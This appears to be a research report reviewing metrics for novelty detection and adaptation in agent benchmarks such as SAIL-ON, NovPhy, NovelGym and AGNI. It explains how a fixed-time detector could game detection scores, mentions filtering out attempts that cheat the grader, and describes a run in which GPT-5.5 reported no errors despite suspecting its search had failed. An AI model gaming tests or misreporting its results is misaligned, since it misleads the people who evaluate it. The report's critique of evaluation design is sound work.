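An agent that declares a change only in the most obvious cases will have a short delay and a low detection rate. In *NovPhy*, an agent called Pig Shooter had the shortest delay of the four agents tested for detection but also the lowest detection rate, an average of about 15% across the eight novelties. Its delay counts only the few trials in which it detected the novelty. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer a slow agent with a high detection rate, because its developers can still work on its speed.

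The organisers of the 2021 Science Birds competition combined the two measures into one score:

detection score = CDT × (longest possible delay − average delay)

The longest possible delay was 40 games, because each trial had 40 changed games and the organisers counted the game in which the agent declared the change. Xue and colleagues report that the agent OpenMIND won with a score of 26.3. It detected the change in 68% of trials, with an average delay of 1.5 games. HYDRA detected the change in 83% of trials, with an average delay of 9.9 games, and scored 25.1.

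This ranking depends on trial length. If each trial had contained 50 changed games, and both agents had kept the same detection rates and delays, HYDRA would have won narrowly. A delay of a few games matters less in a longer trial, which favours the more reliable detector.

Two other entrants, BamBirds and Shiro, had a perfect average delay of 1 game but detected the novelty in only 5% to 6% of trials. Trials began with 0 to 10 ordinary games, so the novelty could be present from the start. These two agents may have declared a change in the first game of every trial, which would be correct only in those with no ordinary games.

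### A detector that only counts

An agent that always waits before declaring a change can do far better than one that always declares it immediately. In Pinto's Angry Birds trials, the change comes after 10 to 20 ordinary levels. An agent that knows this range can declare a change at level 21 of every trial without looking at the game. The novelty is always present by then, so this *fixed-time detector* detects it in 100% of trials and never raises a false alarm.

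Its delay is also short, averaging 5 levels if the change is equally likely to come at any point from 10 to 20 levels in. It misses levels 11 to 20 if the change comes after 10 levels, and no changed levels if it comes after 20. In the table of Angry Birds results, only agent B's result on novelty 14 is as good on both measures. Neither agent can have used this trick consistently, since they often took more than 30 levels to declare anything.

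The same calculation works for two other tests. The delays below follow Pinto's way of counting and assume that all onsets are equally likely.

| Test | Ordinary instances | Changed instances | Always declare at | Detection rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto's Angry Birds study | 10–20 | 100 | 21 | 100% | 5 |
| 2021 competition | 0–10 | 40 | 11 | 100% | 5 |
| NovPhy | 1–40 | 40 | 41 | 100% | 19.5 |

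In the 2021 competition, the fixed-time detector would have scored 34 and easily beaten OpenMIND. The organisers hid the settings from the entrants, but anyone can now read them in the paper by Xue and colleagues.

Kejriwal and Thomas keep the time when novelty begins in GNOME secret, but it varies only "in a narrow range" between trials. Developers might also work out that range from earlier evaluations. Kejriwal and Thomas's good-faith rule would seem to exclude a detector deliberately built to report novelty at a fixed time.

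It is harder to exclude a detector that relies on timing by accident. Developers who tune a detector on practice trials with similar onsets may make it more prone to declare a change as the trial goes on. Under Pinto's protocol, the agent can even rely on a change coming at some point, so it always does better to guess eventually than to stay silent. A careful detector could wait for strong evidence and declare a change at level 21 if none appeared. As long as it raised no false alarms before onset, it would keep its 100% and reduce the average delay below 5.

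### Trials without a change, and later onsets

Evaluators can expose a detector that always reports a change at a fixed time by including trials in which nothing changes, because the detector will raise a false alarm in every one. These trials have to continue past the latest possible onset. If one ended after 15 levels, a detector set to level 21 would never report a change.

The scoring also needs to change. Pinto's CDT requires a correct declaration, so an agent that rightly stays silent throughout an unchanged trial can't pass it. Xue and colleagues require a declaration only if the trial contains changed games, so silence can count as correct.

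Even then, a few unchanged trials make little difference to an overall average. The 2021 competition had 60 trials with a novelty and 10 without. A fixed-time detector would be right in the 60 and wrong in the 10, and still score 86% overall. The competition's detection award covered only the trials with novelties, so the unchanged trials had no effect on it. It is better to report the false-alarm rate in unchanged trials separately, which for the fixed-time detector would be 100%.

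The fixed-time detector detects the novelty in every trial of both NovPhy, which has 40 possible onsets, and Pinto's study, which has 11. Making the onset more variable only increases the detector's delay.

To lower the detection rate of a detector that always chooses the same instance, a benchmark has to make the range of onsets wider than the changed phase is long. If the ordinary phase can last anywhere from 1 to 100 instances and 40 changed instances follow it, the detector's choice will fall within the changed phase in at most 40% of trials. But the ordinary phase would then average about 50 instances, compared with about 20 in NovPhy. In Polycraft, where a game can take up to five minutes, the extra 30 games could add two and a half hours to every trial.

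A longer ordinary phase also lowers the scores of genuine detectors, even though Pinto and colleagues describe their measures as independent of the number of ordinary instances and that number does not appear in the formulas. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each ordinary instance will avoid false alarms in 86% of trials with 15 ordinary instances, but in only 67% of trials with 40. The length of the changed phase matters too, because a slow detector needs time. Some of agent B's detections of novelty 8, which took 53 levels on average, would have counted as failures if the trials had ended after 40 changed levels.

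A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an agent could score by luck. *NovPhy* includes a Random Agent, which shoots in random directions and declares a change when its pass rate shifts. It correctly detected about 28% of trials on average, almost twice as many as Pig Shooter, which aims at the pigs. The Random Agent's declarations come at random points in the trial, so some fall after onset by chance.

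The best agent tested for detection averaged about 45%, which looks much less impressive next to 28% than next to zero. The fixed-time detector's score is even easier to obtain, because evaluators can calculate it from the range of onsets without running any games. If they published both figures with their results, readers could see how much of an agent's detection rate might come from the schedule alone.

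## How adaptation is scored against performance before the change

Evaluators measure adaptation with the task scores they record throughout a trial, such as the share of Monopoly games won, because detection scores don't show whether an agent can still do its task. A score of 60% after a change could be a good or poor recovery, depending on how the change affected the game, so every measure of adaptation compares the score after the change with another score.

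SAIL-ON's evaluators and Pinto's group make three such comparisons. They set the agent's score after the change against:

- a baseline agent's score *before* the change, to see how close the agent comes to ordinary competent play
- a baseline agent's score *after* the change, to see whether the agent copes better than one with no special means of handling novelty
- the agent's own score on the first changed instances, to see whether it improves with practice.

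### The formulas

*Novelty reaction performance* (NRP) makes the comparison with the baseline agent before the change. Holder and colleagues define it as a ratio, where A is the agent's average score and B is the baseline agent's:

NRP = A_after / B_before

A value of 1 means that the agent does as well in the changed world as the baseline agent did in the ordinary one. Pinto and colleagues give the same name to a share:

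NRP = A_after / (B_before + A_after)

A ratio of r corresponds to a share of r / (1 + r), so equal performance (a ratio of 1) gives a share of 0.5 and a ratio of 3 gives 0.75.

*Performance task improvement* (PTI) makes the comparison with the baseline agent after the change:

PTI = A_after / (A_after + B_after)

The overall version, OPTI, covers all the changed instances. The initial version, IPTI, covers the first 10% of them, and the asymptotic version, APTI, covers the last 10%, when scores have had time to settle. Pinto's *asymptotic novelty reaction performance* (ANRP) is calculated the same way as APTI. It uses the baseline agent's score after the change, so it is not a version of NRP, despite its name.

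*Double-ended novelty reaction performance* (DNRP) leaves the baseline agent out and compares the end of the changed phase with its start:

DNRP = A_end / (A_start + A_end)

Published versions of NRP and APTI differ in form and in the instances they count:

| Measure | Source | Form | Changed instances counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRP | Holder and colleagues | Ratio | All, or the first 10% |
| NRP | DARPA SAIL-ON | Ratio | The last 100 |
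| NRP | Pinto and colleagues | Share | All |
| APTI | Holder and colleagues | Share | The last 10% |
| APTI | DARPA SAIL-ON | Ratio | The last 100 |

The choice of instances can affect the score as much as the form of the measure. Suppose a baseline agent scored 0.8 before the change, and the tested agent scores 0.2 on the first 100 changed instances and 0.8 on the next 100. The tested agent's NRP, calculated as a ratio, is 0.63 over all 200 instances but 1.0 over the last 100.

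### One example in every measure

Suppose a baseline agent scores 0.8 before a change and 0.3 after it, and the tested agent scores 0.6 after it. All scores are constant within each phase.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Equal performance gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRP as a ratio | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| NRP as a share | 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| OPTI | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) | 0.67 | 0.5 |
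| APTI as a ratio | 0.6 / 0.3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| APTI as a share, or ANRP | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| DNRP | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.5 |

In the changed world, the agent scores twice as much as the baseline agent, and a quarter less than the baseline agent scored in the ordinary world. Reading the 0.43 as a ratio would wrongly suggest that the agent had fallen to less than half of ordinary performance.

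Each measure leaves something out:

- NRP ignores how the baseline agent does after the change. If it also scored 0.6, the tested agent's NRP would still be 0.75, although its special equipment for handling novelty had gained it nothing.
- OPTI ignores how far both agents have fallen. Scores of 0.06 and 0.03 give the same 0.67 as scores of 0.6 and 0.3.
- APTI ignores speed. An agent that needed 90 of 100 changed instances to reach 0.6 gets the same result as one that was there from the start.
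- DNRP ignores the level of performance. A rise from 0.02 to 0.06 gives 0.75, which looks like a strong result.

Evaluators calculate each measure for every trial and then take the mean, so variation between trials can change the result. If the baseline agent finishes one trial at 0.1 and another at 0.5, its average is still 0.3. Against an agent that finishes both at 0.6, the APTI ratios are 6 and 1.2, with a mean of 3.6 instead of 2.0. The shares are 0.86 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.70, much closer to the original 0.67. Shares are less sensitive to a single trial in which the baseline agent nearly fails, and they can still be calculated if it scores zero, which makes the ratio undefined.

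### A better player or a better adapter

None of these formulas includes the tested agent's own score before the change. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on ordinary instances and the baseline agent scores 0.6, and each loses a third of its score after a change. They now score 0.6 and 0.4, so OPTI is 0.6 and the agent appears to have adapted better than the baseline, though its relative lead is unchanged. Evaluators can check for this by calculating the same ratio for the ordinary instances, which here is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6.

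The Monopoly results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* show why scores after a novelty need to be compared with scores before it. The team's agent won 76.5% of ordinary games, and the next best team's agent won 63.6%. When SAIL-ON's evaluators introduced easy class novelties, such as new kinds of property, the agent won 71.1% and its best competitor 58.4%. The gap was about 13 percentage points both times, so the agent's lead after the change can be explained entirely by its being better at ordinary Monopoly.

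With hard class novelties, the agent won only 28.9% of games, while its best competitor won 43.2%. With medium attribute novelties, such as changed rents, the agent won 94.4%, far more than in ordinary Monopoly. NRP divides each win rate by the baseline agent's score in ordinary Monopoly, so the 94.4% would score more than three times as high as the 28.9%. The agent revises its estimates of rents and dice rolls as it plays, which may have helped, but the win rates alone can't establish how much of the difference came from those revisions rather than from changes that suited its style of play.

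An agent's score can rise after a change even if the agent cannot adapt. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested 30 fixed strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, under 20 changes to its payoffs. They also tested ten fixed poker strategies under five rule changes. They normalised the scores in each pairing so that the two players' results add up to 1. The average over all the strategies is therefore always 0.5, and a change that lowers one strategy's score must raise another's.

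The obvious control is a frozen copy of the tested agent, with learning and novelty handling switched off. If the frozen copy does just as well after the change, the agent was robust and did not need to adapt. SAIL-ON's measures use a separate baseline agent instead. This is easier to arrange when ten teams submit different designs, but it does not separate robustness from adaptation.

### The Angry Birds results

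Pinto's group tried their measures on the same two Angry Birds agents, A and B, from the previous section. They used the average score of three competition agents as the baseline because no single one was clearly the best. They compared the first 10 of the 100 changed levels with the last 10. A bonus novelty raises the best achievable score, a hazard lowers it, and a neutral novelty leaves it about the same.

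| Agent | Novelty | Category | NRP (share) | ANRP | DNRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | Bonus | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| A | 4 | Bonus | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| B | 14 | Bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 18 | Neutral | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| A | 15 | Hazard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 15 | Hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

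Agent B's result on novelty 15 shows the difference between the measures most clearly, because it looks like a failure by NRP alone but is the best in the table by ANRP. Converted to ratios, its NRP of 0.12 means that B scored about 14% of what the baseline agents had scored on ordinary levels, and its ANRP of 0.74 means that it finished with nearly three times their score on the changed levels. The baseline agents must therefore have fallen to roughly 5% of their ordinary score.

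Agent A's result on novelty 2 shows the opposite error. Its NRP of 0.52 means it beat the baseline agents' ordinary score, but the change had made the game easier for all the agents, and A scored slightly lower than the baseline agents on the same changed levels. Pinto and colleagues conclude from A's ANRP of 0.49 that it did not adapt, and from B's 0.51 that it had only a slight advantage. These figures put A about 4% below the baseline agents and B about 4% above them, so the difference between A and B is also small.

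Six of the eight DNRP values are 0.49 or 0.50, which are the hardest to interpret. An agent that drops to 0.3 and stays there has a DNRP of 0.5. An agent that adapts within the first changed level and scores 0.8 from then on also has a DNRP of 0.5, because its first ten levels are as good as its last ten. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and use ANRP to choose between them. For novelty 18, they interpret B's ANRP of 0.57 and DNRP of 0.49 together as a sign that B adapted as soon as the change came.

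An agent whose ordinary way of playing happened to suit the changed levels could also produce the same figures. For novelty 15, B's detection results make this the likelier explanation. B declared that change after missing an average of 8.3 levels, so it played most of its first ten levels before declaring it. If declaring the change had led B to play differently, it should have done better in its last ten levels than in its first ten, but it did equally well in both. Unless B adjusted its play in the first level or two, before it was confident enough to report a change, its large lead over the baseline agents did not come from adaptation.

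A higher DNRP does not always mean better adaptation. Suppose one agent scores 0.2 on the first three changed levels and 0.8 from then on, while another scores 0.2 on the first ten before reaching 0.8. The faster agent averages 0.62 over its first ten levels, but its DNRP is only 0.56, compared with 0.8 for the slower agent.

### Learning curves in NovGrid

A full learning curve avoids much of this ambiguity because it shows the agent's score at every stage. NovGrid, from Balloch and colleagues, produces such curves for agents that learn from rewards. It is a *wrapper*, a layer of software around a grid world called MiniGrid. At the start of each episode, MiniGrid calls one function to reset the world and another to lay out the grid. The researcher chooses the episode in which the novelty appears, and from then on the wrapper calls altered versions of both functions. The number of possible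 actions and the format of the observations stay the same, so an agent can continue without changes to its software. NovGrid comes with 11 novelties, and researchers can add others by writing a new layout function.

It reports four measures:

- *Resilience* is the trained agent's score in the changed world before it has learned anything there, minus the score of an agent that acts at random.
- *One-shot adaptive performance* is the agent's score after a single episode in the changed world.
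- *Asymptotic adaptive performance* is its final, settled score, again minus the random agent's.
- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps it needs in the changed world before its score settles. Lower is better.

The changed-key experiment described at the start of this report used a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door. The agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the random agent never earned any reward. When the other key began to open the door, the trained agent's resilience was only 0.05. After one more episode of learning it scored 0.22, which Balloch and colleagues consider reasonable, though some of the rise could be luck because one episode is a small sample. After about 300,000 steps it settled at around 0.8.

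Resilience approximates a control that SAIL-ON's measures lack, which is a frozen copy of the agent that does not learn after the change. The agent would have scored 0.05 without learning and reached 0.8 with it, so nearly all of its final score came from adaptation. Pinto's experiment has no score without learning for agent B.

Subtracting the random agent's score can be misleading when a change makes the world easier. If lava becomes harmless, for example, a random agent will reach the goal by chance more often. If its score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while the trained agent's stays at 0.9, the trained agent's adjusted score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though it performs as well as before.

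Adaptive efficiency also depends on when an agent's performance counts as settled. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) counts the steps an agent needs to reach 95% of its own final score. An agent that ends at 0.4 has to reach only 0.38, while one that ends at 0.9 has to reach 0.86, so an agent that learns little can appear to adapt quickly. Counting the steps to a common score, such as 0.8, would make agents comparable, although some would never reach it.

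The same work compared three agents on the changed key, averaging over three runs. Dreamer, which learns a model of its world and practises inside it, adapted first, followed by WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules about the world, and then PPO. The work also introduced *update efficiency*, the number of times an agent revises its policy before it reaches its final level of performance. Counting revisions separately from real-world steps is useful because each step takes time and can damage a robot, while an extra revision based on simulated practice requires only computation.

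### NovelGym

*NovelGym* applies learning curves to the longer task of crafting a pogo stick. Its version of the task is easier than the one in Polycraft. The agent starts with some of the tools it needs, and the plan has 13 steps. Evaluation has four phases: the agent trains in the ordinary world, the novelty appears, the agent adapts, and the evaluators test it again. The five measures are:

- the success rate before the change
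- *novelty impact*, the immediate fall in that rate
- the number of steps the agent takes to adapt
- the success rate after it has adapted
- *post-adaptation efficiency*, the change in the time it takes to finish the task.

The experiments compare two kinds of agent. The *hybrid* agent follows a plan until an action fails, then uses reinforcement learning to get back to a point where it can continue planning. The *transfer* agent uses reinforcement learning throughout, training for four million steps in the ordinary world and then continuing to train in the changed one. Each agent also has a version with a curiosity module, which encourages exploration.

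Four of the five novelties tested are harmful: trees break only if the agent uses an axe; the agent can trade only if one square separates it from the trader; fences surround the trees; and the crafting table is on fire and the agent has to put it out with a bucket of water. The table gives averages over ten runs for the versions without the curiosity module, with the hybrid agent first in each pair.

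| Novelty | Fall in success rate | Steps to adapt | Extra steps per task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 0.69 / 1.00 | 68,160 / 114,240 | 117 / 63 |
| Trader | 0.50 / 0.94 | 96,480 / 350,880 | 123 / 89 |
| Fence | 0.41 / 1.00 | 66,400 / 701,760 | 169 / 91 |
| Fire | 1.00 / 1.00 | 252,000 / 127,200 | 143 / 103 |

The hybrid agent adapted faster than the transfer agent to three of the four novelties, and about ten times as fast to the fences. It only has to learn how to get past the step that failed, while the transfer agent has to adjust a policy for the whole task. *NovelGym* reports that the hybrid agents were faster for every novelty, but in its figures for the fire, the plain transfer agent needed only half as many steps as the hybrid agent. Adding curiosity nearly tripled the transfer agent's adaptation time for the fire.

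The last column reverses the ranking. After adapting, the hybrid agent's solutions were slower than the transfer agent's for all four novelties, relative to each agent's own time before the change. This may be because it patches the old plan without reconsidering the rest. A user who expects the world to change again soon might prefer the hybrid agent, and one who expects to live with the fences for years might prefer the transfer agent. (The paper's formula subtracts the time after the change from the time before it, but the published numbers make sense only the other way round.)

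Success after adaptation, by contrast, differs little between agents, ranging from 0.92 to 1.0. The method almost guarantees this, because an agent counts as adapted only once its success rate over five successive training rounds is at least 0.9. Each round lasts 4,800 steps, so no agent could meet the criterion in fewer than 24,000 steps.

The fifth novelty is beneficial because it adds a chest containing everything the agent needs to make a pogo stick. The transfer agents saved about three steps per task, although they could seemingly have finished in four steps instead of the original 13 by going to the chest, emptying it, walking to the table and crafting the pogo stick. The hybrid agents never opened the chest, since they respond only when an action fails and none did. *NovelGym* defines novelty relative to the agent, so it doesn't count the chest as a novelty for them and leaves their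 results blank. As a result, an agent that misses a shortcut gets no score, when it could have received a bad one.

These agents also adapt over a much longer period than SAIL-ON allowed. An episode lasts at most 400 steps, so even the quickest recovery in the table, 66,400 steps, took at least 166 episodes. Pinto's trials, with 100 changed levels, would have ended before that recovery was complete.

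### What should count as success

The measures imply different standards of success. An NRP ratio of 1 means that the agent has regained the baseline agent's performance from before the change. This standard suits people who depend on the agent. The owner of an underwater vehicle, for example, wants it to finish its missions and is unlikely to be satisfied if it finishes only a few, even if that is twice as many as another vehicle. But even a perfect agent may be unable to regain the old level when the novelty is a hazard, and an agent may exceed it without adapting when the novelty is a bonus.

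An OPTI above 0.5 means the agent beats the baseline agent under the same conditions. This is fairer to agents that face a hazard, but a weak baseline agent is easy to beat. Agent B easily beat it on novelty 15 with about a seventh of the ordinary score. If evaluators know the best achievable score after the change, they can measure how much of the possible recovery an agent made. In the worked example, suppose the best achievable score is 0.7 and a frozen copy of the agent would score 0.3. Adaptation could then have gained 0.4 and did gain 0.3, or 75%. In most games nobody knows the best achievable score, which is probably why SAIL-ON relied on baseline agents.

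*NovPhy* also requires breadth. It argues that an agent that truly copes with a novelty should do so in different physical situations. An agent may learn one shot that works against a new fan without learning anything about fans, and an average over similar levels would not reveal this.

Kejriwal and colleagues set the most demanding standard. They distinguish three forms of open-world learning. A system with the *weak* form detects an unexpected event, one with the *semi-strong* form also characterises it, and one with the *strong* form adapts to it in real time. Cohen (2024), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, an article from Kejriwal's institute, presents these forms as progressively more difficult and gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a chicken on a city street. A weak system would detect something unfamiliar, a semi-strong one might identify it as an animal, and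 a strong one would stop or steer around it.

In SAIL-ON, reactions to novelty did not depend directly on detecting it and gained little from characterising it, which gives some reason to doubt that each ability builds on the one before. A car that brakes for any object in its path will avoid hitting a chicken without recognising that anything unusual has happened. Whether that counts as strong open-world learning depends on whether the definition requires detection and characterisation or only the result.

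### Better at the next change

Kejriwal and colleagues require agents to be antifragile, which means they must adapt to one change and also become better at handling later ones. An NRP above 1 isn't evidence of antifragility, because it reflects only a high score after one change. The transfer agents in NovelGym finished their task sooner once the chest appeared, but nobody tested whether this helped them adapt faster to a later change, such as a fence.

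Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, separate antifragility from two weaker properties. A *robust* system keeps its performance stable under disturbances that its designers know or can bound. A *resilient* one returns to its earlier state after a shock. They also propose a formal test. At each stage t, take the gap Δ(t) between the value of the best policy for the environment at that stage and the value of the policies that the system actually used. The *dynamic regret* after T stages is the average gap:

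R(T) = (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)) / T

The system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuation, and fragile if it rises. Gaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 over three successive changes give an average regret of 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.4, so that system is antifragile. Regret is a better basis for the test than the raw score because a later change may lower the best achievable score.

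Their definition covers a whole community of developers and the models they keep revising, so a system can pass because its engineers repair it after every failure. The standard for open-world agents is stricter in this respect, because the agent has to improve by itself.

Jin and Lee admit that antifragility is hard to measure, and existing novelty benchmarks are badly suited to measuring it. Under Pinto's protocol, each trial contains only one change, and the reset that follows erases whatever the agent might have learned about handling change in general. Langley proposes a response curve that covers several changes in one run, which would let the agent keep that experience. Even then, the average gap might fall only because the later changes were easier.

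Comparing two copies of an agent could test whether experience with earlier changes helps it adapt to a new one. One copy would go through three different changes without being reset and then face a fourth, while a fresh copy would face only the fourth. If the experienced copy recovered faster or lost less performance, its experience would be the likely cause, since both copies faced the same final change. The changes would have to differ in kind, because an agent that had already played with a third die would have an advantage when a fourth was added.

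Researchers in lifelong learning, who study systems that learn a long series of tasks, have found it difficult to score even the simpler property of recovery after a drop in performance. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) includes a working measure of whether a system maintains its performance on tasks it has already learned, but reports an unsuccessful attempt to devise one for recovery.

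## Telling failure to notice apart from failure to cope

An agent that scores badly after a change may have missed the change, or it may have noticed it and been unable to deal with it. Developers would fix these failures differently, but a low task score doesn't distinguish them. Detection scores don't reliably distinguish them either, because some agents cope with changes they haven't noticed. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, the Monopoly agent detected only 32% of the novelties in one hard group but won 81.6% of its games. In another hard group, it detected 48% but won only 28.9%.

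Evaluators can separate the two failures by running the same changed tasks twice and telling the agent about the change in only one of the runs. Suppose an agent passes 80% of ordinary tasks and 40% of changed ones when it isn't told. If telling it raises the second figure to 75%, it was mostly failing to notice the change, but if the figure rises only to 45%, it was mostly failing to cope with it.

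The result depends on whether the evaluators tell the agent that a change is possible, when it happens, or exactly what it is, because each disclosure removes a different part of the problem.

### SAIL-ON's red light

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* sets out two conditions for the programme's image and video tasks. In both, the agent receives images in small batches and scores each image against the classes it knows and a single "unknown" class. Under *system detection*, it must also estimate the probability that the world has changed. Under *given detection*, the server sends the agent a signal, nicknamed the "red light" in the programme, that identifies the first image after the change.

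Suppose an agent can classify 50 species of bird, and unfamiliar species start to appear at image 400. If the red light marks this point, the agent can safely sort the first 399 images into the 50 species and answer "unknown" more readily from then on. It still has to decide which later images show a new species, because familiar birds may keep appearing.

Under given detection, the agent learns when the novelty starts but not what it is. If an agent does much better with the red light than without it, it was probably losing points by reacting too late, too early or not at all. If it does equally badly in both conditions, the comparison can't show whether it failed to work out what changed or worked that out but had no good response.

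DARPA SAIL-ON's metrics list the presence or absence of the red light as a setting of each experiment, like the domain and the novelty level, so an agent can receive separate scores with and without it. The program's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* describes the same two conditions for a harder task, in which the agent also sorts unknown images into new classes, but DARPA's evaluation did not use it.

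Even when an agent clearly improves with the red light, part of the improvement may come from saved effort. Holder and colleagues point out that an agent has to divide its resources between detecting a change and accommodating it. An agent that no longer has to watch for the change can spend those resources on the task.

### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh and colleagues tell the agent what has changed, which is more information than the red light gives. Their generator for command-line tasks is called Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI). In AGNI, a task consists of an instruction, an environment (usually a small self-contained computer system) and a grader script that checks the result.

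A successful run usually depends on conditions that aren't stated in the instruction. For example, an agent that saves a file in a folder needs permission to write there. Under this definition, a novelty changes the environment so that one of these conditions no longer holds, while the instruction and the grader stay the same. Breaking a tool that no successful run relies on doesn't count.

AGNI works in six steps:

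1. A language model attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. A model compares the successful and failed attempts and lists the assumptions behind the successes.
3. A model proposes changes that would break those assumptions, five for each relevant kind. The kinds are what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do, and how the environment responds.
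4. A model builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution for it, with one chance to repair mistakes.
5. AGNI checks that the new reference solution passes, that the old one fails, and that at least one of eight fresh attempts passes.
6. A model reads the fresh attempts. AGNI discards the change if any passing attempt shows no sign of adaptation, or if any attempt tries to cheat the grader.

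OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fills every one of these roles. The table gives four of the resulting changes.

| Task | Change | What a successful agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Start a server in the background | A common launch command rejects every attempt | Started the server without that command |
| Count the errors and warnings in some log files | The logs use a different text encoding, so ordinary searches find nothing | Inspected the raw bytes and decoded them |
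| Pack two files into an archive | A hidden setting adds a folder name to each file | Switched the setting off |
| Restore lost edits to a website | The version-control program reuses an old decision and keeps the outdated text | Fetched the right text from the project's history |

These changes differ in how easy they are to notice. The blocked launch command produces an error message, while the log search returns zero, which looks like a legitimate answer. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zeros as suspicious, ran the same kind of search again and then reported that the logs contained no errors.

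### What seven models lost

Singh and colleagues ran seven language models on pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. There were 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2, and each model attempted every version five times. The *adaptation gap* is the difference between the two success rates:

adaptation gap = success on original tasks − success on changed tasks

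The table shows the results for Endless Terminals. The last column is the gap divided by the original success rate, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Original | Changed | Gap in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
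| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |

The other two collections show the same pattern. On TB-Lite, the seven models passed an average of 63.6% of the original tasks and 37.6% of the changed ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, the averages were 56.2% and 39.8%.

The gap in points can understate how much a weak model is affected, because a model can't lose more points than it had. On Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 66.0% to 54.0%, a gap of 12.0 points, while Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, a gap of 14.3. The gaps are similar, but Mistral lost about two thirds of its successes and DeepSeek lost less than a fifth.

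Some model rankings reverse when the tasks change. GPT-5.4-mini beats Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but trails both by more than 12 points on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B leads Grok-4.20 before the change but trails it afterwards.

The GPT-5.4-mini reversal may be partly due to how Singh and colleagues chose the tasks. They sampled the final sets to cover low, medium and high difficulty, and GPT-5.4-mini was one of the two models they used to measure difficulty. Deliberately including changes that GPT-5.4-mini found hard could make it look worse than models that weren't used in the selection. This explanation doesn't apply to GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20.

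Nobody knows whether AGNI's filtering raises or lowers GPT-5.5's own score overall. It removes many of the changes that would hurt GPT-5.5 most, because GPT-5.5 never succeeds on a change it can't handle, and has only a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts on a change it handles one time in ten. But AGNI also removes changes that GPT-5.5 can survive without adapting, which lowers its score.

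A related worry is that the changes target GPT-5.5's habits and might not affect other models. Singh and colleagues found that all seven models used the changed component between 90.7% and 99.0% of the time in every collection, so the changes were relevant to each model.

### What disclosure recovers

In the *disclosed* variant, the agent works in the changed environment, but its instruction includes a note of two to six sentences about what is unusual there. The note must not suggest a fix, an alternative tool or a strategy. Singh and colleagues then calculate how much of the loss the note makes up:

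disclosure gain = success with disclosure − success on changed tasks

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

If an agent passes 80% of ordinary tasks, 40% of changed tasks, and 75% of changed tasks when told about the change, the gap is 40 points and the gain from disclosure is 35 points. The recovery fraction is therefore 35/40, or 87.5%.

On Endless Terminals, the only collection with reported results for this test, disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across the seven models. The average gap was 30.7 points, so disclosure recovered about 22 points, and the models still lost about 9 despite being told what had changed.

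The note tells the agent what has changed, not just that something has, so 71.7% can't be taken as the share of failures that were failures to notice. An agent that knows the log files use an unusual encoding has little left to solve, whereas one that knows only that something about the computer has changed still has to find the change. The note also lets the agent plan around the change from its first command, so it doesn't use any of its 32 turns on an approach that can't work.

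An intermediate condition, in which the note mentions a change without describing it, would separate noticing from diagnosing. It would be the command-line equivalent of SAIL-ON's given detection. Singh and colleagues did not test this condition, but they examined the undisclosed runs turn by turn.

### Recognising a change and diagnosing it

A GPT-5.5-based judge labelled how far each run on a changed task got. An agent *recognises* the change when it treats the evidence as unexpected; merely receiving an error message doesn't count. It *diagnoses* the change when it identifies what is different well enough to guide a fix, and it *revises* its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle.

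| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

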